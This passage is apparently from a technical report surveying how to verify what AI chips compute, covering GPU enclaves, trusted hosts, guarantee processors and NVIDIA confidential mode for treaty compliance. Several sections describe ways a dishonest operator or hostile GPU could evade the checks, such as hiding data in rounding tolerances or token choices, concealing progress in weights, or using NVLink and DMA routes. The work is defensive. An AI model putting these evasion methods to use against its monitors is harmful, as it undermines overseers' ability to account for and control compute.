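In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) avoided rounding by converting the network's numbers to integers and doing all the arithmetic modulo the prime 2²⁴ − 3, which was larger than any value that came up in their networks. The conversion reduced the accuracy of their image classifiers by less than half a percentage point. They also drew the entries of *r* from about a million possible values instead of two, which makes each round far more reliable. With two rounds per layer, a GPU had less than a 1 in 22 billion chance of getting a wrong result past the enclave in a 50-layer network.

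Slalom divides the network between the GPU and the enclave. The GPU does the matrix multiplications and similar operations, which account for nearly all the arithmetic. The enclave checks each result, applies the simple non-linear function that follows, and sends the output back to the GPU for the next layer. The weights *W* stay the same during inference, so the enclave can calculate *Wr* once and reuse both *r* and *Wr*, which is safe only because the host can't read *r*. Each check then needs only about one multiplication for each number going into or out of the layer.

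Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom with a desktop Intel processor and an NVIDIA TITAN Xp. Slalom processed 6 to 20 times as many images per second as the enclave could alone. But by their figures, an unprotected GPU is at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, so Slalom kept at most 40% of the GPU's speed. Checking a matrix product inside the enclave also saved less time than the formula suggests. For matrices with up to 2,048 rows, checking the product was only 4 to 8 times as fast as calculating it. The formula counts multiplications but leaves out the time needed to read the matrices from memory, which probably explains much of the gap.

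### Language models

Slalom's division of work suits image classifiers better than language models. In its *attention* step, a language model calculates a score for every pair of tokens, so the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. Slalom's enclave would then have to apply softmax, a function that turns the scores into weights and takes much more work than the simple functions in an image classifier.

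For a prompt of 6,000 tokens, Llama 3 8B produces about 37 billion attention scores, or 74 GB at 16 bits each. Under Slalom's scheme, the GPU would have to send all of these scores to the enclave, and the enclave would have to send back the softmax results.

Chen and colleagues' VeriAttn system leaves softmax on the GPU and has the enclave check it. It can also check ordinary rounded arithmetic, so the model doesn't have to use integers. The enclave runs its checks while the GPU does the next calculations. They tested the system on Intel TDX with four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. With 6,000-token prompts, it produced the first token 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as a Slalom-style system. When generating 10,000 tokens, it was 3.9 to 5.4 times as fast as the Slalom-style system and 2.2 to 3.2 times as fast as an enclave working without the GPU, which means the Slalom-style system was slower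 than the enclave alone.

A purely cryptographic proof needs no enclave, but it is much slower. Chen and colleagues found that zkLLM, which produces such proofs for language models, took about a hundred times as long as VeriAttn.

VeriAttn doesn't hide the model from the GPU. This would be a serious limitation for a customer renting someone else's machine, but it matters less when the prover owns both the model and the GPU. The prover needs to keep its weights secret from the verifier, and an enclave can do that by reporting only whether the results were correct.

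### Recalculating a sample

An enclave can also repeat some of the GPU's work. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) ran Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters entirely inside Intel's enclaves, and the protection reduced throughput by less than 10%. The main problem is that the enclave runs on a CPU, which is much slower than a GPU. Chen and colleagues compare NVIDIA's H20, which can perform over 145 trillion operations a second, with server CPUs that perform about 1.2 trillion. An enclave could therefore repeat less than 1% of the arithmetic of such a GPU running at full speed.

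The enclave can check the GPU's work after the job has finished. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the company running the job commits to hashes of the model's intermediate states during fine-tuning or inference, and stores the states. The customer can later choose parts of the job for an enclave to recalculate. If the company changes a stored state after committing to its hash, the two will no longer match. The enclave returns only its verdict, so the model's parameters stay private.

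Slalom's methods are harder to apply to training than to inference. Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem because the weights change after every step, which makes precomputed values useless, and because converting a model to integers is harder during training. Recalculating a sample of steps avoids both difficulties.

Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of this approach in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*. They wanted to confirm that a company had trained a model with *differential privacy*, which limits how much the model can reveal about any one person's data. At each training step, the company calculates a *gradient* for each example, which shows how the parameters should change. It limits the size of each gradient, averages them, and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so the company has a reason to leave it out.

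Their enclave holds the official copy of the model and chooses each batch of training data. A training step has four parts:

1. The GPU calculates the gradients, limits their size, and sends the average to the enclave.
2. Only then does the enclave decide at random whether to check this step. In the main experiments, it checked 10% of steps.
3. The enclave releases the random seed for the noise, and both sides update their copies of the model.
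4. If the enclave chose to check the step, it recalculates the average in the background while training continues.

The enclave certifies the model only after every check has passed. The GPU commits to each answer before the enclave decides whether to check it, so a dishonest GPU can't choose to forge only the unchecked steps. Each forged step has a 10% chance of being caught, so the chance of catching at least one of *M* forged steps is 1 − 0.9ᴹ, which is 65% for 10 steps and 99.5% for 50.

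Ge and colleagues tested the system with an RTX PRO 6000 GPU and an AMD enclave that had 64 virtual CPUs. They treated the GPU as untrusted to represent the many older GPUs that have no confidential mode. On language tasks, checking 10% of steps made training 4.4% to 14.9% slower, while training entirely inside the enclave took 8 to 9.2 times as long as on the GPU.

These figures depend on how much slower the enclave is than the GPU. If the enclave takes nine times as long per step and checks one step in ten, checking takes up about 90% of its time, so it can just keep up. At a checking rate of 15%, it falls behind, and the slowdown reached 30% in the worst case. With the 120-fold gap between an H20 and a CPU, the enclave could check only about 0.8% of steps without delaying training. If the prover forged 50 steps, the verifier would then have about a 34% chance of catching at least one.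 That chance would reach 95% only at about 360 forged steps.

The tested models were also small by current standards, with fewer than 400 million parameters. Ge and colleagues fine-tuned the language models with LoRA, a method that updates only a small set of added parameters, so the GPU had less gradient data to send to the enclave. Training all the parameters of a large model would mean sending far more data at every step.

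### Rounding as a place to hide

Recalculation has the same trouble with rounding as Freivalds' test. Ge and colleagues found that the GPU's and enclave's results nearly always differed only slightly, but that a few honest steps produced differences more than ten times as large. If the enclave accepted only the usual small differences, it would stop honest training runs, but if it accepted differences as large as the largest honest one, a dishonest GPU could push the model slightly in a chosen direction at every step.

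In their solution, the enclave adds up the small differences it finds and stops the run if the total exceeds a budget. When it finds a large difference, it recalculates the step at higher precision. If the difference is still too large, it rejects the step. Otherwise, it accepts the step and counts it towards a limit on such cases.

Ge and colleagues proved a bound on how much a dishonest GPU can gain by keeping its changes within these tolerances. For the language models, the hidden changes could add up to about the same effect as 5 to 10 fully forged steps. A GPU that exceeds the bound has at most a 5% chance of finishing the run undetected. The limits must be set for each combination of GPU, enclave and software, so the verifier would need to recalibrate them for new hardware.

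The system's design also allows for a few fully forged steps possibly going unnoticed. Ge and colleagues found that 50 forged steps improved the model's score by less than one point on every task except one, where the gain was about 2.3 points. They don't claim to have tried every possible attack.

### Other work on the same GPU

Checking results can give a verifier strong evidence that the declared work was done. If the enclave chooses the inputs or the training batches, the prover can't have prepared the results earlier, and the enclave's log shows when each result arrived. The verifier can also learn how many operations the declared work needed, which prevents the prover from overstating that number to hide spare capacity. But a correct result doesn't show whether the same GPU also did other work.

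Ge and colleagues' threat model includes a company that trains a second, undeclared model without privacy protection alongside the official one. Their system is designed to stop the company from using forged gradients to steer the official model towards the undeclared one, but not to stop it from training the undeclared model. Every check of the official model could pass while that training continued.

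Confirmed operation counts would make compute accounting more reliable, but an enclave can't detect whether the GPU's remaining capacity was idle or in use. To find out, the verifier would need to know about every job the driver gives the GPU, and the prover still controls the driver.

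## What can a fully trusted host establish about an untrusted GPU?

An enclave can record its own jobs, but the prover's driver can send the GPU other jobs that aren't in that record. If the verifier trusts the whole host, including the driver, the host can log every program, input and command it sends to the GPU. The prover's software still runs on the host, but the prover can't change the operating system.

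There is little published evidence on this setting. Monfared and colleagues suggest that a trusted host could run their timing tests on its GPU, but they didn't try it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) studies a dedicated processor that monitors an AI chip from outside, and some of its analysis also applies to a trusted host. The rest of the argument is inference from how servers work.

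| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The driver allocates the GPU's memory and schedules its work | Wang and Oswald |
| A host that controls the driver can log all the work it requests | Inference |
| The log describes the GPU's real work if the GPU follows its instructions | Petrie and Aarne |
| Hidden work needs a program, inputs and a way out for the results | Inference |
| Some devices can reach the GPU's memory without the host's CPU | Petrie and Aarne |
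| Closing those routes confines hidden work to one server | Inference, untested |

The GPU's vendor might have built something hostile into it, or someone might have replaced its firmware before it reached the server. Signature checks normally prevent such a replacement, but Petrie and Aarne describe an attack that disturbs a chip's voltage at the exact moment of the check, which can make an unprotected chip accept unsigned firmware.

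### Logging the requested work

On NVIDIA GPUs, a program usually writes its commands straight into a queue that the GPU reads, without calling the operating system for each one. The part of the driver that does this is a library inside the prover's program, so the prover could easily alter a log kept there. To keep a reliable log, the host has to control the queues. For example, it could make the prover's programs submit their jobs to a trusted service, which copies each command into the log before passing it to the GPU.

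The log also has to cover the data. A GPU program can act as an interpreter that carries out instructions in its input, so the same program could run either a permitted job or a forbidden one. The host could log a hash of each input, and the prover could keep the originals for later audits.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a GPU might start 10 programs a second, each of which takes 1 KB to describe. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would then add 1 GB a second to the log. Ten programs a second looks far too low for language models. A model with 80 layers that produces 20 tokens a second for each user would normally start at least one program per layer per token, or 1,600 a second. At 1 KB each, that is about 138 GB a day for each GPU, though the entries are repetitive and should compress well.

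Someone then has to work out what the logged programs do. Petrie and Aarne expect counting operations and linked chips to be fairly easy, and recognising gradient descent or reinforcement learning to be harder. They also suggest having a language model review the logs on the prover's premises, so that no confidential code leaves the site. A prover that knows how the check works can keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passes, but it risks a better check later finding the job in the old logs.

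### Work the host didn't request

Like an enclave, the host can confirm that the GPU did the requested work by using Freivalds' test or recalculating a sample. Confirming that the GPU did nothing else is harder.

If everything that enters or leaves the GPU passes through the host, a hidden job can use only the logged traffic and whatever is already on the chip. Hostile firmware could contain the hidden program. Training data could arrive disguised as users' questions, and the GPU could encode the hidden job's results in the declared output by choosing slightly different words.

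That last channel is slow. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter. If the GPU trained such a model and hid one bit of it in each output token, sending it all out at 1,000 tokens a second would take about four years. A few paragraphs of text would take only seconds. A log of all traffic is therefore much better evidence against a hidden training run than against a hidden job with a short answer. The host can narrow the channel by choosing the random numbers used to sample tokens and re-running some of the answers.

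### Routes around the host

All of this assumes that the GPU has no other connections, but a data-centre GPU has several.

| Route | What it allows | What closing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-to-GPU links such as NVLink | GPUs exchange data directly | Disconnect the links, or trust every host in the linked group and combine their logs |
| Network card with direct memory access | Another machine reads or writes the GPU's memory | Pass all data through the host's memory, or use a trusted network card that keeps a log |
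| Other PCIe devices, such as drives | The device exchanges data with the GPU | Restrict which devices can reach the GPU, and inspect the slots |
| Management controller | A small separate computer controls the server, often through its own network port | Check its firmware as part of the trusted host, and log or disconnect its port |
| Data left from earlier work | A hidden job resumes after logging begins | Switch the GPU off long enough for its memory to fade |

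Each route has to be disabled by a component that the verifier trusts. If the host tells a hostile GPU to disable NVLink, the GPU can report that it has done so and keep using the link. A PCIe switch can pass data between two devices without sending it up to the CPU, so the host must configure the switch to prevent this. A radio transmitter hidden on the GPU's circuit board would bypass these measures, and only a physical inspection could find it.

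Closing the routes would also reduce performance. Without NVLink, H100s would have to exchange data over PCIe at about a seventh of the speed. O'Gara and colleagues discuss encrypting the links between chips, which could reveal which chips are connected and limit how many can work together. With untrusted GPUs, separate trusted hardware would have to do the encryption, because a hostile GPU could share its keys.

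The number of GPUs that remain linked determines how much a hidden job can do. Many servers hold eight GPUs, which at 10¹⁵ operations a second each would need about four years at peak speed to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, but only about two weeks to pass the 10²² threshold for monitoring. A rack with 72 such GPUs linked together could reach 10²⁴ in about 160 days. The prover could also train separately on many servers and combine the results later, but it would first have to get each result past the host.

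### Emptying the GPU's memory

A trusted host could shorten hidden jobs further by regularly clearing the GPU's memory. The host decides when declared work runs, so it can pause that work, save its data, fill the GPU's memory with random numbers and read them back. If they all match, the GPU had almost no room for other data. The host then restores the declared job.

On an 80 GB GPU, each of these four transfers would take about 1.25 seconds at PCIe's top speed of 64 GB a second, so the whole wipe would take about 5 seconds. Wiping hourly would use about 0.14% of the GPU's time. Samdorey's wipe, which is designed for a hostile host, takes 43 minutes. A trusted host can keep its random numbers secret until it sends them, and a GPU with nowhere else to store them can't recreate them.

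With hourly wipes, eight GPUs could do at most about 3 × 10¹⁹ hidden operations before losing their progress, which is far below either of the treaty's thresholds. The host would have to wipe all linked GPUs at once, so that none could hold another's data. The wipe would also miss some memory, including the chip's caches and any memory reserved for firmware.

The declared job's saved data leaves a more serious gap. A hostile GPU could hide its progress on undeclared work in the least significant digits of the model's weights and recover it when the host restores the weights. For inference, the host can avoid this by reloading the weights from its own copy. Weights change during training, so a wipe would be much weaker evidence for training jobs. Nobody appears to have tested such a wipe, and real transfers would probably be slower than PCIe's top speed.

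### Readings from the GPU

A trusted host passes on the GPU's built-in readings, such as power draw and memory use, without forging them. But most of these readings come from the GPU's own firmware, which could report that the GPU was idle while it was training a model.

The host can check some of the GPU's readings against its own measurements. The server's power supplies may have separate meters, and the host knows how much data it has sent. If an honest GPU reports receiving more data over PCIe than the host sent, another device is probably writing to its memory. Petrie and Aarne recommend combining independent sources, because an attacker would have to falsify all of them. They consider power use hard to falsify without altering the hardware.

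Even accurate readings can miss hidden work. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists a reading for the share of time in which a multiprocessor has at least one group of threads assigned to it. This reading can be 100% even when the threads are only waiting for data, and if the declared job already brings it to 100%, a hidden job can't raise it. The reading for tensor-core activity is more informative because it counts only the time in which those circuits are active. The energy counter resets whenever someone reloads the driver, so the host should also log reloads.

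These definitions come from the documentation for Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service for data-centre GPUs. The service became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The operator installs a small open-source program, called an agent, on each host. The agent sends NVIDIA's cloud service the GPU's readings and details such as serial numbers, driver versions and network addresses. NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only and limited to data about the machine and its state. This data is enough to find faulty or idle GPUs, but a verifier would also need to know which programs ran and on what data.

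Fleet Intelligence also checks the GPU's firmware, daily or on request. The agent collects measurements signed by the GPU, and another NVIDIA service compares them with the expected values. This check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, gets only the monitoring. NVIDIA says the firmware measurements are signed but doesn't say whether the usage readings are.

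A verifier using Fleet Intelligence would rely on the operator to run the agent unaltered, and on NVIDIA for the firmware, the signing keys and the service that checks the signatures. A trusted host removes the need to rely on the operator, but not on NVIDIA.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers existing performance counters the cheapest basis for metering a chip's work but the weakest against an adversary. They are weak because they were meant for debugging and can be accessed through firmware interfaces.

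### Guarantee processors

A small, purpose-built device may be easier to trust than a whole server. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEGs, are based on this idea, and include the receipt-issuing processors that Petrie and colleagues propose for compute accounting. A *guarantee processor* next to the AI chip monitors the chip's traffic, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the server's CPU, operating system or driver.

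In the strongest designs, the guarantee processor controls an *interlock*, a component on the only path into and out of the chip. An early proposal, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), gives as an example an interlock that all executable instructions must pass through. In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour for long-term research, a job would work like this:

1. The developer's software declares each operation, such as multiplying two blocks of data or sending a block to another chip.
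2. The guarantee processor reads some of the data from the interlock or the chip's memory.
3. It recalculates a random part of the result and compares it with the chip's answer.
4. It logs the operation and checks the log against the agreed rules, such as a limit on total operations.
5. It signs a certificate that the work followed the rules, without revealing the model or the data. If the rules call for enforcement, it can also stop the chip.

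Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be as fast as one of the 192 multiprocessors on a Blackwell GPU, which would let it recheck about 0.5% of the arithmetic. Like a trusted host, it can confirm the declared operations but provides only indirect evidence of undeclared ones inside the chip.

Enforcing a rule about large training runs also requires a total across many chips, and simply adding up running totals would count some work twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept a single running total, the first would add the returned 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, but the true total is 3,000. Petrie and Aarne propose that each guarantee processor keep a separate count for every chip and send the whole list with its data. For each chip, the receiver then keeps the higher of its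 own count and the one it received.

For a million chips, the list would be about 30 MB, which Petrie and Aarne consider small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips typically exchange. But a network card that moves 100 GB a second would need 0.3 milliseconds to send it, which could slow down short messages considerably. The totals are also only as accurate as each chip's own count, which may come from the same performance counters that a hostile GPU could falsify.

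A prover could try to reset the operation count by saving a half-trained model and reloading it later as new "outside data". To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose having an auditor vouch for outside data or making the prover wait before using it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month wait, they estimate that a prover would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations.

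### Where to put the interlock

An interlock closer to the chip's processor observes more of the processor's work but has to handle more data. Petrie and Aarne give rough figures for an H100, including the share of the GPU's computing power needed to encrypt each type of traffic.

| Traffic | Data per second | Computing power needed to encrypt it |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, including the route to the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |
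| NVLink | 900 GB | 3% |
| GPU memory (HBM) | About 3,000 GB | 11% |

They consider the network card the most promising place for outside developers to start, because data-centre operators can already replace it with one from another manufacturer. However, commands from the local CPU and NVLink traffic don't pass through the card. To make the card the only way out, the enclosure would have to contain the whole server, or every server in a linked group. The card could also read the GPU's memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might falsify what it reads.

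Ansari points out that relying on one guarantee processor creates a single point of failure, and that the cost of passing all of a chip's traffic through one is unsettled in the literature. Petrie and Aarne answer only part of that question with their encryption estimates. They suggest, as a rough guide, that developers might accept an added cost of 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulation required it and 20% with high-level political support.

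### Protecting the guarantee processor

A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it. This may be enough to verify past work, since a prover could hardly open thousands of enclosures without leaving traces. A promise about future work needs a *tamper-responsive* enclosure, which disables the chip before an attacker can get around the rules. For example, a mesh of fine conductors in the walls could detect drilling and trigger a voltage surge that destroys the chip.

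The enclosure must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip, and opening it for repairs would undermine the evidence it provides. A large enclosure could include spare chips to avoid repairs, but an attacker could then reach many GPUs by breaking into just one enclosure. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers could probably break the best enclosures available today. Ansari argues that treaties should aim for tamper evidence, as nuclear inspections do, rather than unbreakable hardware.

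Both sides must also trust the guarantee processor itself. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and scanning randomly chosen chips to check that they match it, or using three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority's answer. Dalrymple's talk *flexHEG* (2025) also requires that the hardware contain no covert channel for spying on its owner. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues doubt that rivals can easily agree to trust any one processor, so they tap the data centre's network cables instead. They cite a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

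### How close are FlexHEGs?

Ansari rates FlexHEGs as "requires R&D", the category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum post apparently from early 2026, mentions a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024. These accounts may be compatible, since the prototype Petrie and Aarne mention measures power use and is far from a working interlock.

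Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimate that an outside team would need $10 million to $100 million, and the projects they list add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years. If the devices were easy to add to existing hardware, deployment could begin within two to four years. If chip makers had to build them into new designs, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development.

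According to the forum post, FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024, but none were active when the post was published and progress seemed to have stalled. On Petrie and Aarne's schedule, even a full programme started in early 2026 would have missed the 2027 target by at least a year. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call for a publicly backed research programme to develop the technology.

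## What does a confidential GPU prove, and what does it leave out?

FlexHEGs are still at the research stage, but NVIDIA has sold GPUs with a confidential mode since the H100. In this mode, a GPU works with a CVM, and the two can give a remote party signed evidence of the hardware and software they started with, even if the host is hostile. NVIDIA designed the mode to let customers hide their data from the operator of a rented machine. It only partly helps a verifier who wants to know what the GPU has been doing.

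### From power-on to a signed report

Gu and colleagues worked out how the mode operates on an H100 from NVIDIA's open-source driver, its patents and their own experiments. The main parts are:

1. *Secure boot.* The GPU runs only firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature. One piece of it runs the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the chip.
2. *Device key.* Every GPU leaves the factory with its own secret key burned into the silicon. At boot, the GPU mixes its secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, which signs its reports.
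3. *Session.* The driver inside the CVM and the GPU's system processor agree on a shared secret. They derive 44 separate keys from it, for different kinds of traffic.
4. *Protected memory.* The GPU sets aside most of its memory as a protected region. The data there is unencrypted, and a hardware firewall keeps the host out.
5. *Encrypted transfers.* Data for the GPU still passes through shared memory that the host can read, but the CVM encrypts it first. The GPU decrypts it inside the protected region. Results come back the same way.
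6. *Attestation.* Software in the CVM asks the GPU for a signed report, checks it, and marks the GPU as ready for work.

The firewall seems to mostly work. Gu and colleagues acted as a hostile host and attempted about 4.2 million reads of the GPU's control registers. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value, compared with only 0.02%, or 1,042 registers, with it on. NVIDIA doesn't publish what those registers are for.

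The encrypted transfers have more gaps. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the system processor but not their headers, so the host can see when commands are sent and in what order. The host could also alter the queue's pointers to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The signals that confirm the erasure of freed GPU memory are unprotected too. Gu and colleagues reported these findings to NVIDIA. They couldn't check the route that carries most of the workload, because CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs, is closed-source.

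### What the report contains

A GPU attestation report has 64 records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's boot firmware.

To check the report, the verifier follows five certificates from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root and asks an NVIDIA service whether any has been revoked. It then downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for the versions in the report and compares their hashes with the report's. If everything matches, the verifier knows that the report came from a genuine NVIDIA GPU with known firmware and settings, unless a key was stolen or misused. It also knows which GPU, because each has its own certificate.

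The firmware evidence stays valid for longer than the evidence about the CVM. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the hardware prevents changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset. The software in a CVM can change after launch unless its designers prevent this.

But the report covers only the GPU's firmware and settings, not the programs that later run on the GPU, the models they load, or how many operations they perform.

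The "ready" flag adds little for an outside verifier. According to NVIDIA's release notes for the H100's generation, in full confidential mode the driver accepts no work until the flag is set, but users can set it by hand. This works for a customer who wants the check done, but a prover that controls the software in the CVM could set the flag without checking anything. The verifier therefore has to examine the report itself.

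### Groups of GPUs

Confidential computing is no longer limited to single GPUs. At first, each CVM could use only one confidential GPU, and NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 still describe a mode with that limit.

GPUs of the H100's generation have a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one CVM a whole set of linked GPUs. This mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not the NVLink traffic between GPUs. Blackwell GPUs have hardware to encrypt NVLink traffic as well, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*

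A Blackwell server can also be divided among several confidential tenants. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested a server with eight B300 GPUs, which can be assigned in groups of one, two, four or eight. They ran two two-GPU groups at once, and the GPUs in each were not visible from the other. Within one group, data moved between the GPUs at 510 GB a second. A group of four started up with healthy links, but they didn't run GPU programs on it, and a software fault on the host stopped them from testing all eight together. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran inference and training on eight linked B200s, another Blackwell GPU.

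Attestation doesn't yet cover everything that connects the GPUs in such a group. The GPUs communicate through switch chips, and a program on the host called Fabric Manager sets up the switches and assigns GPUs to groups. A CVM can check each of its GPUs and see whether the links are healthy, but as Yin and Wang point out, it can't confirm which Fabric Manager program is running, how the operator has configured it, or what routing tables the switches hold.

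NVLink encryption should limit the damage a dishonest operator could do to a cloud customer through the switches. A verifier may instead worry about how many GPUs are linked, because that number determines how large a hidden job can be. The verifier cannot yet confirm a cap on that number from attestation alone.

Eight GPUs are also very few for a frontier training run. Larger jobs have to send data between servers, and large training clusters depend on GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) lists this feature as unsupported in confidential mode. Neither of the two Blackwell benchmarks measured training across servers, so they can't show how confidential mode would affect performance in the runs that matter most for a treaty.

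### What confidential mode costs

Arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed. The slowdown comes from moving data and commands across the encrypted boundaries, and its size depends heavily on the software. The B300 results in the table are from Yin and Wang, and the B200 results are from Asad and Grunseid.

| Workload | Hardware | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | B300 | 0.2% |
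| Serving a 120-billion-parameter model at a limited request rate | B300 | 1% |
| Serving conventional models at high load, default settings | B300 | 13–14% |
| Serving mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token | B300 | 25–28% |
| Serving an 8-billion-parameter model, default software | One B200 | 34–39% |
| Serving a 72-billion-parameter model, patched software | One B200 | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
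| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model, tuned software | Four or eight B200s | 1.5% or about 3% |
| Training models of about 40 billion parameters | Eight B200s | 10–13% |

Serving software normally copies the results of one step out of the GPU while the GPU computes the next. In confidential mode, the copy makes the software wait, so the GPU sits idle between steps. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed on one model by changing a single scheduling option.

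Yin and Wang attribute most of the loss to many small memory copies, each with a high fixed overhead, while Asad and Grunseid attribute it to the commands themselves, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In Asad and Grunseid's example, producing one token for each user takes about 185 commands, which adds about 2.2 milliseconds. The two teams used different GPUs and software, so both may be right about their own systems. Their remedies are similar and mostly involve crossing the boundary less often.

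Training loses more performance because the GPUs constantly exchange data over encrypted NVLink, which software can't avoid. According to the forum reply, Blackwell's NVLink encryption would not reduce performance, but Asad and Grunseid measured a 10% to 18% loss in bandwidth. Asad and Grunseid, like Yin and Wang, work for companies in the confidential computing business. Many of Yin and Wang's figures come from a single run, so small differences between rows mean little.

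If a treaty required confidential mode for all training, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would lose the capacity of 1,000 to 1,300 of them, assuming the eight-GPU figures hold at that scale. This 10% to 13% loss is well above the added cost of 1% to 2% that Petrie and Aarne think developers might accept in typical cases.

The speed difference between tuned and default software also matters for compute accounting, because a prover could declare the slow version and secretly run the fast one. Attestation lets the verifier check which version the CVM loaded, as long as the measurement covers the software's settings.

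### From known software to known use

Suppose GPU 4,127's report checks out, and its confidential virtual machine (CVM) loaded exactly the software the prover declared. How much the verifier then learns about the GPU's use depends on what that software can do. An ordinary Linux system with a GPU driver and a programming language could serve a chatbot or train a new model, and its fingerprint would be the same in both cases.

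NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists several threats that confidential computing doesn't protect against, starting with a malicious software image supplied by the model provider. In compute verification, the model provider is the prover, so the verifier has to approve an image that restricts what can run and records what does run.

Gloria Z sketches such a system for inference. The attested software would record basic data about each run, including the computing resources it used, and would regularly add a summary to a public log that nobody can alter without detection. Parts of this already exist in commercial products. Tinfoil, a private AI service, runs a small boot program before anything else in the CVM. This program enforces a measured configuration file, collects the GPUs' attestations and adds the results to the signed report.

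Counting commands can understate how much work a GPU does. To reduce the overhead of confidential mode, Asad and Grunseid recommend recording a long series of GPU operations once and replaying it with a single command. In one of their tests, this replaced 181 separate launches, so a meter that counted commands would register one instead of 181 for the same work. A useful log would have to include the contents of each recording and how often the software replays it.

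Restricting what can run is much easier for inference than for research, because an inference service may use the same program for weeks, while researchers change their code all the time. If the image accepted only approved programs, each change would need a new approval. Letting the image accept and log any program would be more convenient, but someone would then have to work out from the log what the programs did, as with a trusted host.

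### Property attestation with PAL\*M

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete published system for attesting to a particular job. It runs on an Intel CVM with an H100. A *property attestation* links an operation to its inputs and outputs. For example, it can show that a certain model came from running a certain training program on a certain dataset.

A job goes through these steps:

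1. Someone requests an operation, such as fine-tuning, and supplies a fresh challenge and the inputs, or says where to find them.
2. The attested software in the CVM reads the inputs and hashes them.
3. The CPU and the confidential GPU do the work.
4. The software hashes the outputs and adds the GPU's attestation.
5. The CPU signs a report that covers the CVM's software, the operation, the challenge and all the hashes.
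6. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values from a party it trusts. It doesn't need to see the model or the data.

Attestations can form a chain. If the output hash of a data-cleaning job matches the input hash of a training job, the verifier knows the cleaned data went into the training.

Large datasets were the hardest part to design for. They often don't fit in the CVM's protected memory, so they stay on a disk that the host controls. If the software hashed the whole dataset before training, the host could swap some records in between. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record as the training program reads it.

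Training programs read records in random order, which would normally change the combined hash. The system uses a *multiset hash*, which doesn't depend on order. It turns each record into a large number and multiplies the numbers together modulo a 2,048-bit prime *q*:

*H* = *h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ, *n*) mod *q*

Here *dᵢ* is the record at position *i*. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the software can read record 2 before record 1 and still get the right *H*. Including the position in each hash lets the software detect whether the host has rearranged the data. If the software requests record 1 and the host supplies record 2, the product contains *h*(*d*₂, 1), and the final hash is wrong.

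This takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record whatever the job, so the relative overhead is high only when the job does little work on each record. The baseline in the table is the same job in the same confidential environment, so these overheads add to that of confidential mode itself.

| Job | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, data on disk | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
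| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, data on disk | 258 min | 262 min | 1.4% |
| Compressing Llama 3.1 8B to fewer bits per parameter | 774 s | 813 s | 5% |
| Chat of 50 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| A single prompt to Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| Preparing 1% of a book dataset, data on disk | 236 s | 379 s | 60% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues give lower percentages, such as 66% for the single prompt, because they divide the extra time by the new total instead of the original time. When the training data fit in protected memory, the extra time for GPT-2 was about 0.01%.

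The single prompt takes so long because the software spends about 27 seconds hashing the model's 15 GB of weights. It needs to do this only once per chat. A commercial service could probably hash the weights when it loads them and then answer prompts for days without hashing them again.

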